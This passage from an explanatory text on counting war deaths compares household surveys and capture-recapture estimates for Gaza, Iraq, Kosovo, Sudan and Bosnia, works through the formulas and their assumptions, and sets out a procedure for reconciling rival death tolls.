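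Respondents' lies could explain the whole gap with the ministry only if about 136 of the 393 reported deaths were false, or one invented death in every 15 households. The interviewers told respondents that taking part would bring them no material benefit, and the roster made it awkward to add people later. A respondent could still have reported a living relative as dead, and no one checked the answers against death certificates or the ministry's list.

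In a smaller survey, the medical charity MSF (2025) asked its staff in Gaza about deaths in their families and compared the answers with the ministry's list. Most of the violent deaths they reported were on the list, and none of the non-violent ones were. MSF employees and their relatives don't represent Gaza as a whole, so the survey is little help in estimating the total. But it suggests that the ministry was not adding people who had died of illness to its list of war deaths.

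### Israel's position on the ministry's figure

In January 2026, Reuters (2026) relayed Israeli media reports, which cited unnamed senior military officials, that the army had accepted a death toll of around 70,000 in Gaza. Nadav Shoshani, a military spokesman, denied the reports and said that the published details "do not reflect official data", according to The New Arab's *Israel denies accepting Gaza health ministry death toll* (2026). His denial remains the official position. ABC57's *Israeli military reportedly acknowledges 70,000 killed in Gaza* adds that the army would not say whether it had its own figures. If the officials did say this, they conceded a number that hurts their own side, but an anonymous concession carries less weight than a public one.

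ABC News' *Palestinian death toll in Gaza war rises above 74,000* (2026) reports that the ministry's total passed 74,000 in September 2026. The survey's similar figure of 75,200 stops in January 2025, so the ministry's total covers more than 20 additional months of war and ceasefire. The ministry also leaves out missing people and those who died of war-related illnesses and accidents (Camino Gonzalez, *Israel broadly accepts Gaza ministry death toll*, 2026).

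### One team and a quarter of the deaths

In June 2026 Sergio DellaPergola, a demographer at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, and Mark Zlochin, an independent data analyst, challenged the survey in a letter to the journal that had published it. They had reanalysed the survey's public data. The university's press release on AlphaGalileo, *Study Challenges Reliability of Widely Cited Gaza Mortality Survey*, sets out their main objections.

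The most serious criticism concerns a team labelled Gaza9, which did about 8 percent of the interviews but recorded 100 of the 393 violent deaths. Zlochin reports in The Jewish Chronicle that the team's households averaged only 3.7 members, 28 percent of them children. By these figures, about 17 percent of the people on Gaza9's rosters had died violently, compared with about 3 percent on the other teams' rosters. A second team, Gaza3, found about twice the death rate of the rest, and its households were even smaller, averaging 2.8 people.

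Spagat and colleagues had already reported the Gaza9 team's excess of deaths in their paper. Without that team's interviews, their estimate falls to 64,100 (interval 54,100 to 74,100), which is still above the ministry's figure. They found that the team had worked in three shelter clusters that gave priority to bereaved families and in five heavily attacked areas. Its interviews also gave similar results whether or not a supervisor was present. Dropping the team that recorded the most deaths always lowers an estimate, even if every interview was honest, so 64,100 is not necessarily the better estimate.

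Zlochin replies that location cannot be the explanation, because Gaza9 found more deaths than other teams in the same areas. In one case, 10 of its 20 households reported deaths while another team a few buildings away found none. That example does not rule out location, because a shelter for bereaved families could stand next to one that takes anybody.

The small households are harder to explain. The roster describes each household before the war, so deaths during the war can't have made it smaller. A team that left living children off the roster to save time would produce small households, few children and a high death rate. Visiting several shelters with mostly small families could produce the same pattern. Weighting can restore the right share of children in the total, but it can't show whether any children left off the roster were alive. Revisiting a random sample of Gaza9's and Gaza3's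 households would have been the best way to find out.

Spagat and colleagues say in their reply to the letter, as quoted by Zlochin, that the anomalies "were visible from early in the survey and actively discussed". They also suggest that the results may reflect a real concentration of violence, and point to their use of weights. Zlochin objects that the only investigation of Gaza9 that the paper describes came after the fieldwork, and that the paper doesn't mention either team's unusual household sizes.

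The location data raise a separate problem. Ynet's *Top demographers challenge Gaza mortality study, warn of possible double counting* reports critics' claims that several teams worked in the same places, did some interviews outside their assigned areas and mostly visited homes along main roads. If so, the sample was less random than the paper claims, and the confidence interval is too narrow. It is unclear whether this made the estimate too high or too low, since nobody has shown that people near main roads lost more relatives. The complaint about main roads applies mainly to the 70 residential clusters.

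DellaPergola and Zlochin also worry that families split up during the war, so that two groups could report the same death. Spagat had answered this in 2025, when DellaPergola raised it in the newspaper Haaretz. With roughly 400,000 households in Gaza, he wrote, the chance of sampling both halves of a family is tiny. He is right, but splitting can still bias the estimate, because a household that has split in two has twice the chance of selection, and each half reports on the whole original household. This doesn't bias the estimate if families with and without deaths split equally often. But if one household in eight lost someone, and 20 percent of those households split, compared with 10 percent of the others, the survey would overstate deaths by about 8 percent. Households with no survivors have no chance of selection, which biases the estimate downward.

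Finally, the critics note that the survey's estimate of imprisoned Gazans, about 9,600, doesn't match independent detention figures. Spagat had argued earlier that some families may believe a dead relative is in prison, and that some respondents may have included people who had since been released. Either could be true without much effect on reports of known deaths.

Leaving out both unusual teams lowers the estimate by more than a fifth, according to Zlochin, and puts the ministry's figure within the margin of error. The estimate would then be perhaps 59,000, still about 20 percent above the ministry's 49,090. The critique therefore seriously weakens the claim that the ministry missed 35 percent of violent deaths, but it does not support the claim that the ministry inflated its count.

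### Six counts of the Iraq war

Surveys of the Iraq war that began in 2003 led to a much longer dispute. Les Roberts, Gilbert Burnham and colleagues from Johns Hopkins University and Baghdad published two of them in The Lancet, in 2004 and 2006. Iraq's government and the World Health Organization ran the Iraq Family Health Survey, which appeared in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2008. ORB, a British polling company, asked adults how many members of their household had died because of the conflict. Amy Hagopian and colleagues, including Burnham, published another survey in PLOS Medicine in 2013.

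Iraq Body Count, a project that volunteers in Britain and the United States started in 2003, counts documented civilian deaths from violence. It collects press reports of these deaths, compares them and adds information from hospitals, morgues and other records.

| Source | Sample | Period | What it counts | Estimate (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lancet, 2004 | 988 households, 33 clusters | March 2003 – September 2004 | Extra deaths from all causes, without Falluja | 98,000 (8,000–194,000) |
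| Lancet, 2006 | 1,849 households, 47 clusters | March 2003 – July 2006 | Extra deaths from all causes | 655,000 (393,000–943,000) |
| | | | Violent deaths only | 601,000 (426,000–794,000) |
| Family Health Survey, 2008 | 9,345 households, 971 clusters | March 2003 – June 2006 | Violent deaths | 151,000 (104,000–223,000) |
| ORB, 2008 | 2,414 adults | March 2003 – August 2007 | Household members killed by the conflict | 1,033,000 (946,000–1,120,000) |
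| PLOS Medicine, 2013 | 2,000 households, 100 clusters | March 2003 – June 2011 | Extra deaths from all causes | 405,000 (48,000–751,000) |
| Iraq Body Count | None | March 2003 – June 2006 | Documented violent deaths of civilians | About 48,000 |

Some of these figures measure different things. The 2004 and 2013 estimates include people who died because hospitals and water supplies failed, while Iraq Body Count leaves out combatants and every death that no source recorded. But the 2006 Lancet survey and the Family Health Survey both estimated violent deaths over almost the same months, and their results differ fourfold. Their ranges don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

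ORB's range is far too narrow for a survey of this kind. Its interviewers also didn't list who had lived in each home before the war, so respondents could more easily include relatives from elsewhere.

In 2004 Roberts and colleagues had the same difficulty as the Gaza researchers. About two thirds of the violent deaths in their sample came from a single cluster in Falluja, which US forces had attacked that April. They left that cluster out of their main estimate, which made the estimate more cautious but excluded the place with the heaviest fighting. Even without Falluja, the interval stretched from 8,000 to 194,000 because the survey had only 33 clusters.

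### The dispute over the 2006 survey

According to the published method, each team in 2006 picked a main street at random, then a residential street crossing it, then a house on that street, and interviewed that household and its 39 nearest neighbours. Neil Johnson, Michael Spagat and colleagues argued in 2008 that this would miss homes far from main streets. If car bombs, patrols and gun battles were more common near main streets, the survey would overestimate the death toll, an error they called main-street bias.

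Their model compares people whom the teams could reach with people whom they couldn't. Let n be the number of people out of reach for each person within reach. Suppose the area within reach is q times as deadly as the rest, and everybody spends a share f of their time in their own kind of area. The survey then overstates the death rate by the factor

R = (1 + n) × a / (a + n × b)

where a = fq + (1 − f) is the relative risk for people within reach, and b = f + (1 − f)q is the relative risk for everyone else. Johnson and colleagues suggested q = 5, n = 10 and f = 15/16. That gives a = 4.75, b = 1.25 and R = 3.0, which would reduce 601,000 violent deaths to about 200,000.

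The result depends heavily on n. A value of 10 means the teams could reach only one person in eleven. If they could reach two thirds of the population, n would be 0.5 and R would be only 1.3. Burnham and Roberts replied that the published description was incomplete and that the teams had also included residential streets that didn't cross a main street. They did not produce lists of the streets the teams had chosen from, so outsiders couldn't settle the question. The Gaza critics could name individual teams and trace their routes because Spagat and colleagues had published that information.

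The American Association for Public Opinion Research censured Burnham in February 2009 for refusing to disclose basic facts about the survey, such as the wording of its questions. He was not a member of the association, and it did not judge whether his estimate was correct. Later that month Johns Hopkins barred him from leading research on human subjects because interviewers had recorded respondents' names, against the approved plan. The university compared the original forms with the survey's data and found no errors that affected the estimate. This comparison rules out tampering with the data after the forms came in, but it could not detect households that an interviewer had invented.

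Iraq Body Count's founders disputed the survey's estimate in 2006. They calculated that, if it was right, about 1,000 Iraqis had died violently every day in the first half of that year, and record keepers had noticed fewer than a tenth of them. The survey teams had also asked to see death certificates for 545 deaths and saw 501, so if the estimate was right, officials should have issued about half a million certificates for violent deaths that appeared in no official total. Burnham and colleagues answered that local doctors kept issuing certificates while the central system for counting them had broken down. Iraq Body Count had a stake in the dispute, since its own total would look badly incomplete if the survey was right, but its argument doesn't depend on that total alone.

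Spagat was a critic of the 2006 survey long before he led the one in Gaza. In a 2010 article in Defence and Peace Economics, he presented what he considered evidence of fabricated data and concluded that the survey added no reliable knowledge about deaths in Iraq. Roberts and Burnham rejected this, pointing out that cluster surveys are standard in wars and disasters. They also noted that, for the months both of their surveys covered, the second gave 112,000 extra deaths, close to the 98,000 from the first. This agreement is only modest support for the 2006 survey, because the first survey's confidence interval was so wide and the same Iraqi researcher, Riyadh Lafta, led the fieldwork both times.

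Although the British government publicly rejected the survey's estimate, the defence ministry's chief scientific adviser privately called the study's design robust and close to best practice. He was judging the design, but the critics' strongest doubts are about how the teams carried it out.

Critics also attacked the authors' motives. Roberts had asked The Lancet to publish the 2004 paper before the US presidential election. He said he wanted both candidates to promise to protect Iraqi civilians. His request is a reason to check the work closely, but it isn't evidence that anyone changed an answer.

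The Family Health Survey had a much larger sample but needed large corrections. Its teams couldn't visit 115 of the 1,086 planned clusters, mostly in the dangerous provinces of Baghdad and Anbar. The researchers filled these gaps using Iraq Body Count's figures to estimate how much deadlier those places were. They then assumed that households had failed to report about 35 percent of deaths, which raised the violent death rate from 1.09 to 1.67 per 1,000 people a year. Without that second correction, the total would have been about 99,000 rather than 151,000.

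The interviewers worked for the Iraqi state, and the Health Ministry helped run the survey. In 2006 followers of the cleric Muqtada al-Sadr controlled that ministry, while his militia was killing Sunnis. Roberts argued that families would hide violent deaths from such interviewers or give another cause for them. This is a good reason to think 151,000 is too low. But for the true number to be 601,000, families would have had to hide five of every six violent deaths, because the survey's uncorrected estimate was 99,000.

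The 2013 survey is stronger evidence against the 2006 result because Burnham helped to write it. Hagopian and colleagues estimated 405,000 extra deaths over more than eight years, just over 60 percent of them violent. That is roughly 250,000 violent deaths, less than half the number the 2006 survey estimated for the first 40 months. Respondents in 2011 may have forgotten some early deaths, and many of the worst-affected families had left the country. Hagopian and colleagues added at least 55,000 deaths for families who had emigrated, but this closes only a small part of the gap. The 2006 estimate is therefore probably much too high, though nobody has shown exactly why.

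King and Mukaigawara tested the 2013 data for respondents who might have exaggerated deaths among their siblings. For each cluster, they ranked the answers by how much each one raised the estimated death rate, set aside the most extreme, and tried to predict those from the rest. Honest answers should follow a fairly smooth curve. In several clusters, the most extreme answers were much higher than predicted, and the prediction errors shrank when they removed those answers. They suggest trimming some answers in such clusters, but warn that a respondent who reports losing 19 of 20 siblings may be telling the truth. The test can't distinguish exaggerated deaths from real ones without information from outside the survey.

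## Linking independent lists to estimate the harm that all of them missed

Capture-recapture can be used where interviewers can't reach people's homes for a household survey, because it needs only lists of cases that different people compiled, perhaps years earlier and for other purposes. The method comes from counting animals. Biologists catch some fish in a lake, mark and release them, then catch a second batch. If a quarter of the second batch has marks, the first batch was probably about a quarter of all the fish in the lake. Researchers who count deaths compare lists of victims in the same way, and one could do this with overlapping AI incident databases.

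### The estimate from two lists

Suppose that N people died. The first list contains n1 of them, the second contains n2, and m people are on both. If the lists are independent, the first list should contain the same share of the people on the second list as of all the dead:

m / n2 = n1 / N

Solving for N gives

N = n1 × n2 / m

Two lists of 500 names with 250 in common therefore give an estimate of 500 × 500 / 250 = 1,000 deaths. Together the lists contain 750 different people, so an estimated 250 deaths are on neither list. The approximate standard error is the square root of n1 × n2 × (n1 − m) × (n2 − m) / m³, which is about 32 here, so the 95 percent interval runs from 938 to 1,062.

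The estimate depends on four assumptions, which Manrique-Vallier, Price and Gohdes (2012), in *Multiple Systems Estimation Techniques for Estimating Casualties in Armed Conflicts*, call strong:

- The population is closed, meaning that both lists cover the same place, period and kind of death.
- The researchers match the lists correctly.
- Every death has the same chance of getting onto a given list.
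- The lists are independent, so a person on one list is no more and no less likely than anyone else to be on the other.

Two lists that cover different months break the first assumption. They will share few names even if each is complete for its own months, and the estimate will be far too high. Some deaths may also stay out of the estimate however many lists are added. If a village was cut off from everyone who kept a list, its dead could not appear on any list, and the overlap between the lists contains no information about them.

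### Matching the names

Record linkage means deciding which entries refer to the same person, first within each list and then between lists. In *Killings and Refugee Flow in Kosovo March* (2002), Ball, Betts and colleagues linked records from four lists of ethnic Albanians killed in Kosovo between March and June 1999. They wrote the report for the international tribunal that tried Slobodan Milošević, the former Yugoslav president. Three of the lists came from interviews by the American Bar Association, Human Rights Watch and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). The fourth came from exhumations that international teams carried out for the tribunal.

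Of more than 62,000 reported deaths, about 52,000 were anonymous, such as ten bodies a witness might have seen by a road, and nobody could match these reports reliably. Named reports were also hard to match. Interviewers who didn't know Albanian wrote the surname Krasniqi as Krasnici or Krasniki, and coders rejected some true matches because two villages 83 kilometres apart are both called Pograde. Coders treated similar names as the same person unless something else clearly separated them, such as an age difference of 20 years or more. When they compared the lists with each other, at least two coders judged each possible match. The coders agreed in 94 percent of 18,462 decisions, and one of the report's authors settled the rest. After matching, the 9,569 named reports yielded 4,400 different people killed in the period.

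Mistakes in matching have a large effect because the formula divides by m. In the example with 1,000 deaths, missing 25 of the 250 true matches raises the estimate to 500 × 500 / 225, or 1,111. Wrongly matching 25 pairs of different people lowers it to 909. When in doubt, Ball and colleagues preferred too many matches to too few, so that any error would understate the killings. This was sensible because a defendant was bound to attack the evidence.

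False records on one list also inflate the estimate by more than their own number, as Spagat (2014) explains in *A Triumph of Remembering*. If someone adds 50 invented victims to the first list, the estimate rises by 100, to 550 × 500 / 250 = 1,100. Each invented name counts double because the second list contains only half of the real deaths. If the same 50 names are on both lists, the estimate rises by only about 8, because the false matches make both lists look more complete than they are.

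### How stakes and access make lists dependent

The other two assumptions often fail together. The next table shows two invented wars with 1,000 deaths each. In the first, each list contains 80 percent of urban deaths but only 20 percent of rural ones, because its compilers work in towns. In the second, supporters of side A compile list 1 and supporters of side B compile list 2. Each group records 80 percent of the killings by the other side and 20 percent of those by its own.

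| | True deaths | On list 1 | On list 2 | On both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban deaths | 500 | 400 | 400 | 320 | 500 |
| Rural deaths | 500 | 100 | 100 | 20 | 500 |
| **First war, all deaths** | **1,000** | **500** | **500** | **340** | **735** |
| Killed by side A | 500 | 100 | 400 | 80 | 500 |
| Killed by side B | 500 | 400 | 100 | 80 | 500 |
| **Second war, all deaths** | **1,000** | **500** | **500** | **160** | **1,562** |

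In the first war, a person on list 1 probably died in a town, so they are probably on list 2 too. This positive dependence enlarges the overlap and makes the estimate too low. In the second war, a person on list 1 was probably killed by side B, and side B's supporters tend to leave such people out. This shrinks the overlap and makes the estimate more than 50 percent too high, even though both groups were hiding deaths. The 95 percent intervals are roughly 710 to 760 for the first war and 1,400 to 1,730 for the second, and neither contains the true value.

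Estimating each group separately gives 1,000 deaths in both wars, because the lists are independent within each group. But the analyst has to know which groups matter, and the lists have to overlap enough in each one. Ball and colleagues wanted an estimate for every two-day period in each of four regions, which divided their 4,400 people among 192 tables. In 122 of those tables, more than ten of the 15 possible combinations of lists were empty. Separating deaths by perpetrator also depends on a label assigned by people with a stake in the number. If the two organizations recording deaths in the second war each blame the other side for every killing, their lists name opposite perpetrators for all 160 people who appear on both.

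Unequal chances of being recorded do not bias the estimate if one of the lists covers every group equally. Suppose list 1 contains 50 percent of both urban and rural deaths, while list 2 still contains 80 percent of urban deaths and 20 percent of rural deaths. The overlap is then 200 + 50 = 250, and the estimate is exactly 1,000. A shorter list that covers every group equally can therefore be more useful than a longer one with the same gaps as the other lists.

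The rival lists from Iran show how far the formula can go wrong. Iran International said that fewer than 100 of the 6,634 dead it had information on were among the 2,986 names on the government's list. Taking 100 as the overlap gives 6,634 × 2,986 / 100, or about 198,000 deaths. This is nearly five times the 42,000 that President Trump cited, and a smaller overlap would make the estimate even higher. Either people on one list were less likely to be on the other, or the matching missed most of the people who were on both, and the formula is useless in either case.

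People who compile a list can also push the estimate down by copying names from another list. In the example with 250 shared names, suppose the compilers of list 1 add 100 names from list 2 that they hadn't found themselves. Their list grows to 600 and the overlap to 350, so the estimate drops from 1,000 to 857, even though every name is genuine. Compilers often share names for good reasons, so an analyst needs to know who first recorded each death.

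### What a third list adds

With three lists, it becomes possible to estimate some of the dependence instead of assuming there is none. Suppose the first war also has a third list, which contains half of all deaths in both towns and villages. The analyst doesn't know who was urban and sees only these numbers:

| | On list 3 | Not on list 3 |
|---|---|---|
| On lists 1 and 2 | 170 | 170 |
| On list 1 but not list 2 | 80 | 80 |
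| On list 2 but not list 1 | 80 | 80 |
| On neither list 1 nor list 2 | 170 | ? |

Everyone in the middle column is known, so that column shows how strongly lists 1 and 2 depend on each other. This is usually measured by the odds ratio, which would be 1 if the lists were independent. Here it is (170 × 170) / (80 × 80), or about 4.5. If the dependence is equally strong among people who are not on list 3, then (170 × ?) / (80 × 80) has the same value, and the missing number is 170. Adding it to the 830 recorded deaths gives the correct total of 1,000.

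A log-linear model does the same thing in a more general form. It predicts the number of people with each combination of lists:

log(expected number) = u + u1 + u2 + u3 + u12 + u13 + u23

The term u1 applies only to people on list 1, and u12 only to people on both list 1 and list 2. A positive u12 means that these two lists share more people than independent lists would. There are seven terms and seven known numbers, so the model fits the known numbers exactly. If n101 stands for the number of people on lists 1 and 3 but not 2, and so on, the estimate of the deaths that all three lists missed is

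n000 = (n111 × n100 × n010 × n001) / (n110 × n101 × n011)

The model leaves out a term for interaction among all three lists, and the data can't show whether this is right. Suppose 1,000 deaths are split evenly between urban and rural areas, and each list independently contains 80 percent of the urban deaths but only 10 percent of the rural ones. The lists then miss about 369 deaths, but the formula estimates only 144. With four or more lists, analysts can include some three-way terms, but Manrique-Vallier, Price and Gohdes found that it is then unclear whether a violated assumption makes the estimate too high or too low.

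Analysts can also drop the terms for some pairs of lists, which gives a more precise estimate if those pairs are independent. With three lists, each of the three pair terms can be included or left out, so there are eight possible models.

In *Deaths, injuries and detentions during civil demonstrations in Sudan*, Dahab, Abdelmagid and colleagues (2019) fitted all eight models to three lists of protesters killed between December 2018 and February 2019. The lists came from a diaspora group called the Independent Movement, a doctors' union and an anonymous website named Lest We Forget. Together they contained 69 deaths, and the models' estimates of the number missing from all three ranged from 1 to 16. Dahab and colleagues averaged the models, giving more weight to those that fitted well with few terms. More than half of the weight went to the model that links only the Independent Movement and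 Lest We Forget. This link is plausible because both took names mainly from social media, while the doctors' union also heard directly from hospital staff. The weighted average was 6 missing deaths, with an interval of 2 to 31, which brings the estimated total to 75.

Only the Independent Movement's list was available for 1 March to 5 April, so capture-recapture was impossible. The estimate for that period assumes that the list still contained 73 percent of deaths, as it had until February, which scales its 14 deaths up to 19. Two lists were available again for four days in April and gave 23 deaths, bringing the total to about 117, compared with the 29 that the government had confirmed.

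The choice of model matters much more when lists overlap little. For *Population mortality before and during the COVID-19 epidemic in two Sudanese settings*, AbuKoura, Checchi and colleagues (2024) asked community leaders, cemetery caretakers and members of a local committee in the village of Abu Haraz to list everyone they knew of who had died since January 2017. The researchers analyzed only the 162 people who were aged 15 or older and had died since the start of 2018. Estimates of the deaths missing from every list ranged from 56 to 310 depending on the model, and the weighted average of 203 had an interval of 41 to 1,344. AbuKoura and colleagues concluded that the daily death rate rose 5.5-fold during the pandemic, but the rise would be about threefold under the model that assumes the lists are independent.

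### Kosovo

Of the 4,400 named dead in Kosovo, 73 percent were on only one of the four lists, so many other deaths were probably on none. The two-list formula gives six estimates, one for each pair of lists. Human Rights Watch had 685 names and the OSCE 1,786, with 224 in common, which gives about 5,460 deaths. Human Rights Watch and the bar association, which had 1,528 names, shared only 108, which gives about 9,690. Four of the six estimates were below 7,155, the lowest total that Ball and colleagues got by adding anonymous victims to the named ones. The likely reason is positive dependence between the lists.

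Ball and colleagues therefore turned to log-linear models. Four lists allow 113 models of the standard type, of which nine fitted the data acceptably. Those nine gave totals from 9,824 to 22,923. They excluded five of the nine for fitting too well, since a model with many terms can reproduce chance patterns in the data. From the other four, they chose the one with the lowest misfit score, which is the chi-square statistic divided by its degrees of freedom. Chi-square measures how far the predicted counts are from the actual ones, and the degrees of freedom are the 15 known counts minus the number of terms in the model. The table shows the four finalists and the best-scoring of the five excluded models.

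| Estimated killings | 95% interval | Misfit score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,356 | 9,002–12,122 | 2.2 | Chosen |
| 9,824 | 8,449–11,632 | 2.4 | Finalist |
| 20,734 | 16,813–25,889 | 2.5 | Finalist |
| 20,550 | 16,708–25,585 | 2.7 | Finalist |
| 12,741 | 10,202–16,742 | 0.3 | Excluded for fitting too well |

The chosen model scored only slightly better than one that estimated twice as many deaths. Without the exclusion, the same rule would have picked a model that estimated 12,741. Ball and colleagues set the cut-off after seeing how well each model fitted, and the excluded model had no more terms than the finalist that estimated 9,824 deaths. Their choice was cautious, because only one of the nine models gave a lower total. But the published interval of 9,002 to 12,122 was calculated as if the chosen model were correct, so it leaves out most of the uncertainty.

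Kosovo is unusual because the Humanitarian Law Center and its sister organisation in Kosovo later tried to record everyone killed or missing because of the war between 1998 and 2000. *Evaluation of the Database of the Kosovo Memory Book* (Krüger and Ball, 2014) describes the resulting database. Staff went through 30,009 documents about 18,001 people. They accepted someone as a war victim only if they had a court judgment or two independent sources, and they did not count two members of one family as independent. They accepted 13,517 people, rejected 2,881, some of whom turned out to be alive, and left 1,603 undecided.

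The database seems to be nearly complete. Krüger and Ball compared it with ten other sources, including four that its makers had never seen, and found no one who was clearly missing from it. They thought several tens of the undecided cases might be real victims. The total has since risen by only 108, to 13,625, according to the Humanitarian Law Center's *Kosovo Memory Book*. Ball had a stake in this evaluation because he had also led the 2002 estimate, but a household survey from 2000 provides a separate check. It estimated 12,010 violent deaths up to September 1999, with an interval of 5,500 to 18,300, and Spagat found 12,965 in the database for the same period.

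For the three months that the 2002 estimate covers, Spagat counted 9,790 violent deaths in the database, compared with the estimate of 10,356. The difference is 6 percent, and 9,790 is well inside the interval. The models that gave about 20,000 were far too high.

But the match is probably less close than it looks. The estimate was for Albanians, and Spagat doesn't mention leaving other victims out of the database count. Albanians make up 80 percent of the whole database. If the share was the same in those three months, about 7,800 Albanians died and the estimate was a third too high. The share was probably higher at the peak of the violence against Albanians, so the true error is likely between 6 and 33 percent. Spagat expected an overestimate anyway, because the lists from 1999 probably contained some of the people whom the Humanitarian Law Center later rejected.

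The regional figures were also less accurate than the total. They were 22 to 37 percent above the database in the north, south and east and 13 percent below it in the west, so some of the errors cancelled out in the total.

### Gaza

Zeina Jamaluddine and colleagues applied the method to the war in Gaza in a 2025 Lancet study. They estimated that 64,260 people had died of traumatic injuries by 30 June 2024, with an interval of 55,298 to 78,525, as Spagat and colleagues report. The Health Ministry had counted 37,877 by then, according to the Scimex press release *Deaths from traumatic injury in Gaza ‘exceptionally high’ and under-reported*. The ministry's count was 41 percent below the estimate, so the estimate was 70 percent higher than the count, not 41 percent higher as the press release says. Spagat and colleagues put the shortfall at 39 percent, perhaps because they used a later version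 of the ministry's total.

The ministry supplied two of the three lists. One was its own record of deaths. The other came from an online form it opened on 1 January 2024, after its normal registration system had broken down, where relatives could report deaths with a name, age, identity number and place. The NZ Herald reported that the researchers compiled the third list by hand from obituaries on social media. Few people were on more than one list, which is why the estimate is so far above the ministry's count. The estimate covers only deaths from injuries, and The Journal reported that it also leaves out thousands of missing people believed to be under rubble.

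A death on one ministry list could be either less or more likely to appear on the other. Relatives had less reason to fill in the form if a hospital had already recorded the death, which would reduce the overlap and raise the estimate. But a family with a working hospital nearby may also have had a working internet connection and many friends to post an obituary. Deaths in those families would appear on several lists while deaths in isolated families appeared on none, and the estimate would be too low. With three lists, the models can allow for dependence between pairs, but not for a shared cause that affects all three.

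The result therefore varies with the model. Across the models the researchers found plausible, the confidence intervals ranged from 47,457 to 88,332. Even the low end of that range is 25 percent above the ministry's count.

Failed matches are another possible source of error. eRaider, a website hostile to the study, argues that the researchers missed many matches because some records were in English and others in Arabic, spellings differed, and some ages were wrong. That worry is reasonable for the obituaries, which often lacked identity numbers. But failed matches are unlikely to explain the whole gap. To turn 37,877 deaths into 64,260, the researchers would have had to miss about 41 percent of true matches, according to the two-list formula, which is only a rough guide for three lists.

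### How much the agreement in Gaza proves

The Gaza Mortality Survey estimated that the ministry's figure was 35 percent below the number of violent deaths up to January 2025. Spagat and colleagues call the similarity to the 39 percent from the linked lists "rare cross-methodology validation". The survey used none of the ministry's records, and leaving children off a roster would cause a different error from failing to match two spellings of a name. Because the two methods have such different weaknesses, their similar results make both estimates more credible.

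But both answers are imprecise. Across all plausible models, the linked lists imply that the ministry's count was 20 to 57 percent too low, while the survey's interval implies 23 to 43 percent. Ranges this wide could easily overlap even if one of the central estimates was badly wrong. The periods also differ by six months, during which the ministry may have become better or worse at recording deaths.

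Both methods also depend heavily on relatives, who answered the survey, filled in the ministry's form and probably wrote many of the obituaries. A family that wrongly believes a missing son is dead could add him to both estimates. When a whole household died, there was nobody to interview and perhaps nobody to fill in the form, so both methods may miss the same victims.

Only the survey helps test the accusation that the ministry invents deaths. The linked lists add almost no evidence, because invented names on the ministry's lists would also have raised the estimate, probably by more than the number of names invented, and the ministry's count would still have looked too low.

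The linked lists are more useful for judging how many deaths the ministry missed. Leaving out the two interview teams that critics distrust would reduce the survey's estimate of the ministry's shortfall from 35 to about 17 percent, just below the lowest value the linked lists allow. This is some reason to think the full survey is nearer the truth, although the shortfall could have shrunk between June and January.

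The later study *Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation* (Gómez-Ugarte, Chen and colleagues, 2025) models deaths and life expectancy in Gaza by adjusting the reported toll for under-reporting. It relies on Jamaluddine's study for information about the size of that adjustment, so it should not count as a third confirmation.

Researchers could learn more by matching a survey to the lists person by person. A random sample of households comes closest to a list with even coverage, so the share of the deaths it finds that also appear in the ministry's records would directly estimate how complete those records are. If the ministry had recorded 65 percent of violent deaths, roughly 255 of the 393 in the Gaza survey should be on its list. MSF made such a comparison, but only for its own staff and their families. Interviewers would have to record names, though, which can endanger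 respondents.

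## Reconciling rival counts and publishing the result

Person-by-person matching can also help two parties who each have a list and distrust each other's total. They can find out which cases make up the difference instead of arguing about the totals.

### Accounting for the gap

1. The parties agree on one harm definition and one period, and set aside every record that falls outside them.
2. They match the remaining records case by case.
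3. They sort the unmatched records by cause. A record may fall outside the agreed definition or repeat a case already on the same list. Otherwise, either the other party never heard of the case (coverage), or it knew of the case and labeled it differently (judgment).
4. They send only the disputed judgments to a panel that both accept.

Suppose a ministry reports 400 deaths from a bombing campaign and a monitoring group reports 1,000. The ministry counted civilians from January to June, including some who died of illness after hospitals lost power. The group counted until August and included fighters. They agree to count civilians killed by weapons from January to June, and then sort all their records:

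| | Group's records | Ministry's records | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the agreed definition or period | 330 | 25 | 305 |
| Duplicates | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Unknown to the other party | 190 | 55 | 135 |
| Known to the other party, which rejected them | 140 | 20 | 120 |
| On both lists | 290 | 290 | 0 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **400** | **600** |

Just over half of the gap comes from differences in definition and period, and a fifth comes from disputed judgments. A dead man's record belongs in the first row if both parties agree that he was a fighter, and is a disputed judgment if they disagree.

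Each party then reads the other's files on the 245 cases it had never heard of. They accept 225 and dispute 20, so the panel receives 20 + 140 + 20 = 180 cases. It accepts 90, rejects 60 and cannot decide on 30. That gives 290 + 225 + 90 = 605 confirmed deaths, or 635 if all the undecided cases are real. Splitting the difference between 400 and 1,000 would have given 700, which is more than the 695 different people on the two lists who could fit the definition.

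The parties should agree on the panel's members and standard of proof before they know which cases are in dispute. The panel should also check a random sample of the 290 agreed cases, since both lists may rely on the same wrong source. The final figure will still include only documented cases.

If one party keeps its files closed or ignores the other's evidence, as the coalition did with some of Airwars' answers, an outsider can explain only part of the gap between the counts and should report the rest as unexplained.

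### How Bosnia's death toll fell by half

According to East Ethnia's *How many fatalities in the BiH war?* (2005), the most common claim for years after the 1992–1995 war in Bosnia and Herzegovina was that 200,000 to 300,000 people had died. Bosnia's government and foreign media routinely used 200,000. That figure was an estimate with no supporting list of names, so nobody could check it case by case.

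Mirsad Tokača, a Bosniak (Bosnian Muslim) who had served in the Bosnian police forces during the war, set out to replace it with a list of names. His Research and Documentation Center in Sarajevo began full-scale work in 2003, starting from existing lists such as one by Muslims Against Genocide. The staff added army records, lists of missing people, wartime newspapers, names from hundreds of cemeteries and thousands of witness statements. By July 2006 they had 246,736 records, many of them duplicates, and had approved 96,895 as separate victims. In June 2007 they announced a total of 97,207, with 57,523 members of the armed forces and 39,684 civilians, according to Heil's *Bosnia's Book of the Dead*. About two thirds of the dead were Bosniaks.

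Tokača and the embassies of Norway and Switzerland had invited three outside experts to assess the database. Ball, Tabeau and Verwimp (2007), in *The Bosnian Book of Dead*, compared 50 randomly chosen records with the original documents. Those documents supported 869 entries. The staff had entered 855 of them correctly, made mistakes in nine and left five blank. One of the 50 records was a duplicate. That suggests about 1,900 duplicates in the whole database, but the sample was so small that the interval ran from 0 to about 5,700. A computer comparison then found several thousand possible duplicates. When the experts deleted the 8,000 most likely duplicates, the breakdowns by ethnicity, sex, place and date shifted by less than 2 percent.

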